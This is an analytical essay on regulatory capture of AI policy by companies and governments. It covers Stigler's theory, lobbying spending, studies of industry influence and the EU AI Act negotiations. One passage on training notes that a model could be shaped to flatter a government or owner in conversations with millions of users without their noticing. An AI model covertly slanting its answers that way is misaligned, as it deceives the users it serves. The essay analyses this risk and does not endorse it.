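# Regulatory Capture of AI by Companies and Governments, and Decentralised Governance as a Safeguard

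## What regulatory capture is, and why AI is exposed to it

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest because those the policy should constrain have influenced it. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and banks. Opposing sides in debates over artificial intelligence now often accuse each other of it. Some say that AI companies are blocking laws, while others say that the largest companies want laws that would shut out smaller rivals. A related worry is that governments, which write the rules for AI and also want to use it, may shape either the rules or the systems to suit whoever holds office.

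### Stigler's theory

The theory behind the idea dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated regulation as a good that industries buy from politicians. He argued that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit, whereas many economists of the time assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. An industry may want to use the state's power to compel for four things: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, measures that hurt substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and price-fixing. Cash is often the least attractive, because new firms can enter the industry and claim a share. Stigler argued that the United States used oil import quotas instead of cash because quotas kept the gain among existing firms. The quotas cost the country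 $5 billion a year or more, although $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners equally well.

A democracy can pass such rules even when the losers far outnumber the winners, because a small group of producers is better at getting its members to pay for political action than a large, scattered public. Stigler took this idea from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). Suppose a rule moves $1 billion from 100 million people to five firms, so that each person loses $10 and each firm gains $200 million. If a $20 million lobbying campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by 30 percentage points, it is worth 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million, to each firm. Any one of them would fund it alone if the other four contributed nothing. An equally effective counter-campaign would be worth 0.3 × $1 billion, or $300 million, to the public, and would cost 20 cents per person. But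 no one person's 20 cents changes the result, everyone is protected whether or not they pay, and for most people just finding out about the rule would take more than $10 worth of time, so nobody runs the counter-campaign.

Elections correct less of this than one might hope, because each voter casts a single vote on many policies at once. If a representative refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten have a reason to fund a replacement. Stigler observed that a representative cannot keep his seat by relying on the combined votes of everyone who opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies or unnecessary navy shipyards.

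Stigler overstated his case. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that within a decade or so of his paper the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, and companies had lost many fights against environmental and consumer rules. His data were also thin. He found that states with longer railway hauls, where trains competed less with trucks, allowed heavier trucks, and he took this as a sign of the railways' influence. But sparsely populated states would also have long hauls, and they may have allowed heavier trucks because those trucks endanger fewer people there. His account of which groups organise has held up better than his claim that industry usually wins.

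### Influence, capture, and two kinds of bad rule

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and definitions have multiplied since. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of American policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues give a workable definition for AI. They define capture as a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Failed lobbying is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad law that legislators wrote without any company's help or a good law that companies asked for. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and even desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies have. The number of lobbyists indicates how hard an industry is trying to influence policy, but showing capture also requires evidence of what the lobbying achieved and whom it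 hurt.

Regulatory capture can make rules either too strict or too weak. The strict form, which Stigler had in mind, produces requirements that incumbents can afford but rivals cannot. The weak form leaves rules absent, diluted or unenforced. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI use the term only for the strict form. That usage probably leaves out the larger part of the problem. The Harvard scholars Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to reduce regulation, which they call corrosive capture, is now considerably more common than efforts to expand regulation.

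A strict rule can also do good while favouring incumbents. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American drug makers must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which large firms manage more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their compliance costs drove many smaller banks out of the market. Whether either is capture depends on whether the added safety was worth the lost competition and whether incumbents influenced the costly requirements. A company lobbying against a safety law can exploit this ambiguity by claiming that the law favours its bigger competitors. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some such accusations from companies with an interest in the matter.

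### How influence works without bribes

Information capture exploits regulators' need for information. In the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's account, summarised in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), interest groups can overwhelm American agencies with complex material because administrative law requires the agencies to consider every submission. Wei and colleagues use the term more broadly, for anything companies do to shape what policymakers know, including influencing which problems reach the agenda.

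James Kwak, a law professor, added the concept of cultural capture to explain why bank regulators had loosened so many rules before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Bribery and self-interest did not seem enough to explain it, since many regulators sincerely believed that deregulation served the public. Kwak named three sources of such beliefs, which ProMarket lists as group identification, status and social relationships. Officials give more weight to people who seem to belong to their own group, people they look up to and people they know. The idea is persuasive but very hard to test. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause and that nobody collects data on whose children go to school together.

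The revolving door is the movement of people between an agency and the companies it regulates. An official who hopes for a better-paid job in the industry has a reason to treat it favourably, and one who came from the industry may still share its outlook. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) mentions a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later to become a vice-president at a regulated company. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible in this case but stress that it is far from proven. Restricting such moves would also make it harder for agencies to recruit people who understand the technology.

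Groups that lobby for their own profit often have allies who want the same policy for moral reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the supporters of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained customers when the legal shops closed. Politicians could serve the bootleggers while citing the Baptists' moral reasons, and the Baptists then monitored enforcement. Nobody has systematically confirmed the pattern as an empirical law, so it is most useful as a prompt to check whether a policy's moral supporters have allies who profit from it. The moral argument may still be right when such allies exist. In AI policy, people who fear catastrophes from advanced systems may back the same licence requirement as a company that would profit from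 it. Defenders of free speech or open research can likewise end up allied with companies that want no rules at all.

### When the state does the capturing

Stigler also recognised that the state may single out an industry and use it for purposes that are not the industry's own, and that a political party with no serious rival can charge more for its protection. In the 1980s, the law professor Fred McChesney developed a theory of the state's side of this exchange, which he called rent extraction. A rent is a return obtained through politics. McChesney (2002), in *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform*, contrasts rent extraction with rent creation, which looks similar because companies pay politicians in both. In rent creation, the politician sells a favour, such as a legal cartel, and both sides gain. In rent extraction, the politician threatens a harm and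 sells relief from it.

McChesney's example is a $1 tax on a six-pack of beer. Brewers who have already paid for plants and advertising need returns above their running costs to recover that money, and the tax would reduce those returns. They will pay up to the expected loss to make Congress drop the idea. Revenue from the tax would go to the treasury, whereas contributions made to stop it go to the politicians' own campaigns.

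Like the brewer, an AI developer that has spent billions on data centres cannot easily recover its investment. It can also offer officials things a brewer could not, such as a model whose answers please them. The theory's weakness is that outsiders cannot tell a threat from a sincere proposal. When a legislator drops a safety bill after receiving donations, the industry may have bought him, he may have introduced the bill to attract the money, or he may have changed his mind.

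Officials can use public power over a technology for partisan or personal ends without taking any payment. They can steer a contract to a friendly company, open an investigation into an unfriendly one, or press a developer to change what its system tells people about the government. Wei and colleagues' definition refers to industry influence, so it does not cover these cases. The broader definition does, because rules for AI should constrain governments as well as companies, for example in surveillance and policing. Officials who keep those limits weak, or who use a safety power against their critics, are distorting policy that should constrain them. Strengthening the regulator, the usual answer to corporate capture, also gives whoever controls the government more power to misuse.

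### Four features of AI that raise the exposure

Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry can invest more in a campaign for legislation. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are few, and most are in the United States and China. The worked example's figure of five firms is about the right order of magnitude. Developers' customers can partly counter their influence. Stigler expected an occupation to have more trouble obtaining a protective licence where its customers could organise, and he found that states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. Banks, hospitals and software companies that buy AI systems have their own lobbyists and don't want to take on legal responsibility that developers have shed. This opposition is missing where the burden falls on the public at large.

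The second source of exposure is regulators' dependence on companies for expertise. The people who know most about a new model work for the company that trained it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on earlier legal scholarship to argue that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively, and so turn to experts from the regulated industry. This dependence makes information capture easy, even if everyone involved is honest.

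The speed of AI development also exposes its regulation to capture. As Dickinson describes it, legislators and agencies have to guess where the technology is going and write rules before the questions have settled. Formal rulemaking has also become so slow and legally risky that American agencies increasingly avoid it and rely on guidance and informal enforcement, which outsiders find harder to follow. Every revision reopens the negotiation, and the organised parties are the ones who turn up each time. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to the general law of fraud, contract and liability for harm, which courts already apply to everyone. That would leave large companies without a special statute to shape, but it would do little against capture by weak rules, because a company that lobbies for no AI law would get what it wanted, and courts generally act only after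 someone has been harmed.

Finally, governments see military and intelligence value in advanced AI. A company can argue that a burdensome rule would help a foreign rival, and officials will find that claim hard to check and risky to ignore. Secrecy around defence work hides the deals that follow. AI's strategic value also gives governments a motive to dictate to developers, so it raises the risk that either side will capture the other.

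### Three points where a tilt can enter

Studies of capture have traditionally focused on the law and its enforcement. A legislature can set a threshold that happens to exempt a favoured company, or pass a sound statute but give the agency too little money to apply it. With AI, capture can occur at two further points, because the product itself answers questions, gives advice and increasingly carries out tasks.

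One route to capture is the model's training. Alignment means making an AI system pursue intended goals and values. A model can be well aligned in this technical sense and still serve a very narrow interest, so it matters whose goals and values it pursues. Developers shape a model's behaviour through the data they choose, the answers they reward during training and the standing instructions they attach to the finished model. Whoever controls these choices can make the model flatter a government or an owner in conversations with millions of people, without any change in the law, and users may have no way to notice.

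Capture can also occur at deployment, when a trained model is put to use and someone decides who may use it and for what. A company can withhold its best system from competitors or critics. A government can insist on uses that the developer has ruled out, or reserve a capability for itself. A statute that only requires safety tests before release, however strict, does not regulate what the model favours or who may use it.

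### Judging capture when the public interest is in dispute

Anyone who alleges capture needs some view of what the public interest required, and on AI there is no agreed view. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 distinct goals for regulation, including preventing harm, innovation, fairness and competitiveness, and several of these conflict. Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes using statutes as the standard, so that capture happens when special interests pull policy away from the aims the legislature enacted. This works well when an agency fails to apply an existing act, but it helps little where the legislature has enacted almost nothing, as the United States Congress has on AI, or where the industry shaped the statute itself. Kwak reports another test, from Michael Levine and Jennifer Forrence, under which capture exists when self-interested regulators choose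 policies that an informed public would not support. This test can apply even where no law exists, but someone still has to judge what an informed public would support.

The deregulation that preceded the financial crisis looks like capture in hindsight, but Kwak grants that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy, and that the regulators had plausible arguments at the time about cheaper credit. He finds it more useful to ask why the agencies so often chose, from several defensible positions, the one the banks preferred. This is probably the better approach for AI too, because it focuses on a pattern of decisions and the means of influence behind them, and does not require agreement on the ideal policy.

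Claims of capture also need careful evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission created by the act could be made useful and would adopt the railways' view as it aged. Scholars and politicians have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways had captured one of the earliest national regulatory agencies in the United States. Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted. A leaked memo in which an AI lobbyist boasts of having written a bill would need the same caution.

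### Two remedies that pull apart

Proposals to protect AI policy from capture tend to recommend either decentralised governance or a binding agreement. Decentralised governance divides authority among several bodies that can each act without the others' permission, so a company or party that wins over one does not control the rest. A binding agreement is a treaty that, unlike a declaration or a pledge, creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. It can hold governments to limits that they would otherwise relax for their own companies or for themselves. But each approach tends to weaken the protection the other provides. Dividing authority invites regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move their activity to the jurisdiction with the most convenient rules, and a small regulator may be easier to capture than a large one. A treaty can prevent such arbitrage, but usually by giving a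 central body the power to set standards, inspect or punish, and a company or government that captured that body would control the rules for every member state.

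## What studies of industry influence on AI policy have found

Researchers have documented industry influence on AI policy far better than the harmful outcomes that would make that influence regulatory capture. They have interviewed policy experts, coded news stories, added up lobbying spending and counted the sources that companies and others cite to regulators.

### What policy experts told interviewers

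Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They found AI policy experts through published lists, web searches and referrals, and sought people with differing politics and employers. Ten interviews were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and similar bodies, five were with academics and researchers, and two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time.

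The interviewers showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers discuss and in what terms. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence through universities in 10. Experts in nine interviews discussed what Wei and colleagues call information management, mostly companies withholding facts about their models and training data. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were important at the time.

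Agenda-setting can work through ordinary arguments. Companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or that more safety meant less innovation. They also steered discussions toward technical detail. The former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, when the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more. Groups with a political stake in AI but no engineers struggle to take part in such discussions.

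Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them, an economist, thought the worry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. A licence costs little by comparison, so it would keep out few rivals who could otherwise enter. The argument is weaker for start-ups that adapt existing models at a fraction of the cost, because a licence could still shut them out.

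Most interviewees also did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy. There was little to capture, since neither the United States nor the European Union was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. Some expected more people to move between government and industry once such rules existed, because companies would want to hire whoever had written them.

The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. The fifteen mentions of agenda-setting show that informed outsiders widely noticed it, but not how often it worked. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The aide may have arranged the second seat, or Microsoft may have got it because of its size.

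### What appears in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, worked mainly from news reports. They first listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. Direct influence on policy includes lobbying and private meetings, and conflicting involvement includes the revolving door. Market influence includes dominant companies setting standards for everyone else. "Elusion of law" includes breaking laws, interpreting them in a self-serving way and retaliating against whistleblowers. The largest category, epistemic and discourse influence, includes funding research, hyping the technology and playing down its risks.

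The researchers then applied the list to 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a private forum where they had been sharing news about AI regulation, and they used these to check that the list worked. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around four events: Britain's AI summit of 2023, the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the summits in South Korea in 2024 and France in 2025. A search for those periods returned 24,629 results, which the researchers narrowed to 181 relevant Reuters articles before drawing their sample.

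The researchers counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms across the 100 articles, 79 in the 25 forum articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. Eleven Reuters articles contained none. Discourse influence and elusion of law were the most common mechanisms. The researchers also recorded the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15%. Appeals to the national interest, such as the need to win an AI race, came third, and competitiveness appeared in 12%.

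These frequencies depend heavily on who picks the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Neither set can include private meetings that journalists never hear about. Copyright disputes with AI companies, however, usually make the news, which may be one reason lawbreaking ranks so high. The frequencies also depend on whom journalists quote. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis that found 67% of quotes in the New York Times's AI coverage came from technology companies and 6% from civil society.

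The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article independently. Before they compared notes, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on.

Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their categories are also wider than the definition that Wei and colleagues use. Birhane and colleagues count a company that ignores a privacy law, although it may not have influenced any policymaker, and an official who repeats an industry argument, although he may have believed it before he met anyone from the industry. They urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but their count of 249 instances is not enough to support that on its own. Their list of mechanisms is probably more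 useful, because investigators can use it to decide what to look for.

### What companies spend on lobbyists

American law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to disclose their spending every quarter. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much, according to Financial Times figures cited in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Older technology firms still spend more. In the second quarter, Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million, compared with $1.2 million for OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

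The gap narrowed in the third quarter. The Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia had together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in Washington, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year before. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists filings of $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, which total only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the discrepancy to accounting, since Nvidia reports under a tax-law method and the other two under the lobbying statute. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it does not obviously explain why the reported total is higher than the sum of the filings, so the lower figure is safer.

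On either figure, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on US lobbying than in any previous quarter. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, Anthropic and Nvidia have now passed $2 million in a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least that much in every quarter since 2021.

Companies have more lobbyists than the public interest groups that oppose them can afford. Fortune (2026) reported that six firms (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. According to Truthout, groups concerned with AI risk and civil rights typically spend in the low six figures a year, while a large defence or technology firm may spend millions. The music industry is an exception. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than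 $1 million in 2025, which Bloomberg Government describes as rivalling Nvidia's spending. Stigler's theory would predict this, because record companies are few and know what they stand to lose.

Lobbying disclosures are a rough guide even to how much organisations lobby on AI. The research group OpenSecrets counted 158 organisations lobbying on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023, but it searched the forms for the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI". In TIME's *Big Tech Is Dominating the AI Lobbying Frenzy in Washington*, two congressional staffers said that they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but that more of them now brought up AI. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a form listing a bill does not show whether the company supports each of the bill's provisions. The lobbying totals also omit election spending,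 for which AI investors and executives have pledged tens of millions of dollars.

Companies may also spend more on lobbying in response to government action against them. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to stop the release of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, which would give any company a reason to hire lobbyists. In an interview, Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute and advised the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, attributed the soft federal AI rules to the industry's lobbying campaign. But she also said that the industry had resoundingly lost its fight in Congress over state AI laws. She may be right about the federal rules, but an administration determined to stay ahead of China might have chosen them without the lobbying.

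### Who brings evidence to regulators

Much lobbying takes place in private, but American agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite written comments before issuing it. This gives companies an opening for information capture in Wagner's sense. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked whether companies supply more technical material than other commenters. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI, then removed mass-produced letters and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared commenters, controlling for comment length.

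Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Business comments cited mostly websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited laws and government documents far more than individual firms did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations.

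They also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, 5% of the total. Of these, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

These results count against the idea that companies flood AI consultations with evidence, a problem only one of Wei's interviewees had raised. They fit better with the complaint that companies withhold information, since a company that keeps its test results private will have few to cite. But the method may understate what businesses supply, because the researchers removed appendices and could have counted a technical report on a company's own site as a website. They also could not observe what companies told officials in meetings.

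Tran and colleagues also could not test whether any of this evidence affected the rules, because many of the consultations have not yet led to one. The research they review on other subjects is mixed. Early studies found little sign that business comments carried special weight. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors later found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups while rejecting their requests, which Love explains as a way to make a rule easier to defend in court.

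An agency may adopt a rule that matches a company's request because it reached the same view by itself. Proving that influence changed the outcome would require some way of knowing what the agency would otherwise have done. A researcher could start with a specific request, such as the attempts Wei's interviewees described to raise the computing threshold at which the EU's AI Act treats a model as advanced, then compare successive drafts to find the change and check whether governments, courts or other groups had been pushing the same way. Interviews can help researchers choose which requests to trace, and comments and lobbying forms can help date them, but none of the AI studies described here traces a request to a changed rule and excludes the other explanations.

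### Who pays for AI research

Officials who distrust lobbyists may consult academics, many of whom depend on the same companies. Training and studying large models takes more computing power than most universities own, so academics often need a company's help to do this work. Birhane and colleagues also describe companies funding doctoral programmes and employing scholars who still publish under a university's name. They cite Joseph Bak-Coleman and co-authors, who in 2025 listed other ways AI companies can skew findings, including publishing internal research selectively and obstructing independent studies.

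Companies can have this influence without changing anyone's opinion, by supporting people who already agree with them, as one of Wei's interviewees pointed out. Suppose ten researchers are evenly split over whether some risk is serious, and companies give computing time only to the five who doubt it. Those five will probably publish more, so an official who reads the literature will find more papers doubting the risk than calling it serious, even if all the papers are honest.

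Industry sponsorship has evidently not kept criticism of industry influence out of academic conferences, since Wei and Birhane presented their papers on the subject at conferences where technology companies are major sponsors. It is much harder to find out whether sponsorship has affected the number or subjects of critical papers, because nobody can count studies that researchers never began.

Industry's role in research also affects when rules are made. AI companies often call for "evidence-based policymaking". Tran and colleagues find these calls hard to reconcile with how little evidence the companies cite, and describe them as a potential delaying tactic, referring to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If a government agrees to wait for evidence, and companies hold most of the data and computers needed to produce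 it, the companies have some control over how long the government waits.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue, in Tran and colleagues' summary, that technical claims about AI safety can also redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. A developer might, for example, publish its own safety test, offer to apply it, and then argue that a legal requirement would be redundant. Wei's interviewees were similarly worried about the scaling policies and voluntary commitments that companies announced in 2023, which they thought would set the agenda for regulation. But a company with a good safety test also has good reason to publish it, and a legislature may be wise to copy it. The argument explains why and how a company might use safety work to avoid regulation, but whether a particular test is a substitute for oversight depends on how good the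 test is and whether anyone outside the company can run it.

### Governments' need for industry expertise

Defenders of industry involvement argue, with good reason, that governments know too little about AI to regulate it alone. One of Wei's interviewees described how Facebook had allowed racially targeted housing advertisements, and said that such violations sometimes continued for ten years because enforcement officials did not understand what was happening. Their lack of understanding was enough to delay enforcement, even without lobbying. Regulators also value outside knowledge. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

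Industry's expertise is hard to separate from its advocacy. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange's representatives, former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer. The staffer also thought that having more technical staff in Congress, some of whom companies have paid for, sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. These staff may have prevented unworkable rules, or they may have adopted the industry's view of what is workable.

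Birhane and colleagues list the claim that lawmakers misunderstand technology as one of the narratives companies use to justify capture. The claim is sometimes true, though, and researchers cannot tell when by coding news articles. An agency with its own engineers can find out by asking a developer for the test results behind a claim and rerunning some of the tests. Wei and colleagues accordingly recommend public money for technical staff, better government salaries, and funding for universities and auditors that does not come from AI companies.

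However, such staff are scarce, and technology companies compete for them. If many regulators share authority over AI, each will need its own engineers, whereas one large agency could pool them in a proper laboratory.

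## The EU AI Act, its code of practice and its postponement

The European Union's AI Act is a good place to look for capture because anyone can compare its successive drafts with what companies asked for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. Parliament and the member states' governments then negotiated the text, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest duties fall on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Companies could try to weaken these duties when legislators negotiated the text, when experts wrote detailed guidance on compliance, and when the Commission reconsidered the deadlines.

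### OpenAI and the high-risk label

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents that TIME obtained from the Commission through freedom-of-information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. They were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, which would bring strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work.

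The version that Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted both that amendment and earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now noticed a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. OpenAI had asked for a very similar exemption, giving the example of a system that drafts job descriptions.

OpenAI therefore got most of what it asked for, but its paper may not have been the reason. Google and Microsoft had already made much the same argument, and OpenAI said that policymakers had invited its comments. The outcome was also not clearly bad for the public. Parliament replaced the blanket label with specific duties for developers of foundation models, then the term for powerful models trained on large amounts of data. These developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose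 whether they had trained on copyrighted material. These duties were lighter than the high-risk regime, but they probably suited the technology better, since a developer cannot foresee everything customers will do with a model.

### France, Germany and their start-ups

Technology companies spent the following months lobbying against the new duties. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, calculated that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. But the decisive opposition came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models, in a paper seen by Euractiv (2023). Developers would follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. According to Agence Europe, developers would publish technical sheets listing each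 model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, and the law would focus on how the models were applied.

The German start-up Aleph Alpha had been asking for a law of this kind. It met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, and it argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate uses of models but not the models themselves. In France, President Macron had dinner with representatives of the start-ups Mistral and Dust. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next.

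Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, also helped Mistral. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing, confirms that he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, through his consultancy, and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* reports that France's transparency authority had barred him for three years from lobbying or owning shares in the technology sector. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the lobbying ban more narrowly, as a ban on lobbying his former colleagues in government. PYMNTS reported that Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the Act. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, denied the allegations and pointed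 to the transparency authority's role in preventing conflicts of interest.

O told the hearing under oath in May 2026 that his views had not changed. Corporate Europe Observatory had contrasted his lobbying with a remark he made in office in 2022, that "we need more regulation". The remark is compatible with his lobbying, because O objects to regulating models by the computing power used to train them but supports strict rules for risky uses. His dates are less convincing, because he said that the provisions he opposed appeared in September 2023, whereas Parliament had adopted duties for foundation models in June, though he may have been thinking of the computing threshold. Even if he was sincere, he had a financial interest in the outcome and access that few critics of the industry could match.

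The final deal, reached in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks, fell between Parliament's position and that of France, Germany and Italy. It dropped most of the binding duties that Parliament wanted for models, including checks on fundamental rights. It kept transparency rules and added further duties for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only one model above that threshold at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4, though developers have since trained many more. The three governments did not get the penalty-free regime they had proposed, but Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

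The weaker text matched what Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted, but the governments had their own reasons for wanting it. An internal German economics ministry memo of April 2023 had already recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the press attention the subject was getting. Chatham House attributes the French and German campaign to concerns over competitiveness. Ministers who want a national champion are easily persuaded to exempt it from regulation, so company pressure and industrial policy are very hard to separate here. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes a late push by Washington at an earlier stage of the talks, but American government pressure explains less, since France and Germany were trying to build rivals to American companies.

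The industrial argument looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied on the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. If French ministers did not know about those talks when they were weakening the law for the sake of European independence, they lacked a fact that mattered to the decision, which would be a case of information capture.

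### Writing the code of practice

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late and left the provisions on it rather vague. A code of practice was supposed to fill in the details. The code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code for the Commission's AI Office. They started in September 2024 and took input from nearly 1,000 participants in four working groups, according to Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025).

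Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but the developers had much better access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that the AI Office invited developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Nearly half of those invited were American companies. About 350 other organisations were limited to large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance, voted for the ones they liked and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

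Hearing developers separately made practical sense because they would have to carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all. But developers also had a bargaining advantage because the code was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. The Commission could publish a code that disappointed a human rights group, but rejection by the largest developers would have embarrassed it.

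The second draft divided risks into systemic ones, which developers had to assess and reduce, and others that they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the mandatory list to the optional one, and the third draft moved it. The third draft also softened copyright duties. A duty to check the copyright status of datasets obtained from others became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information, and a ban on uses that infringe copyright became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

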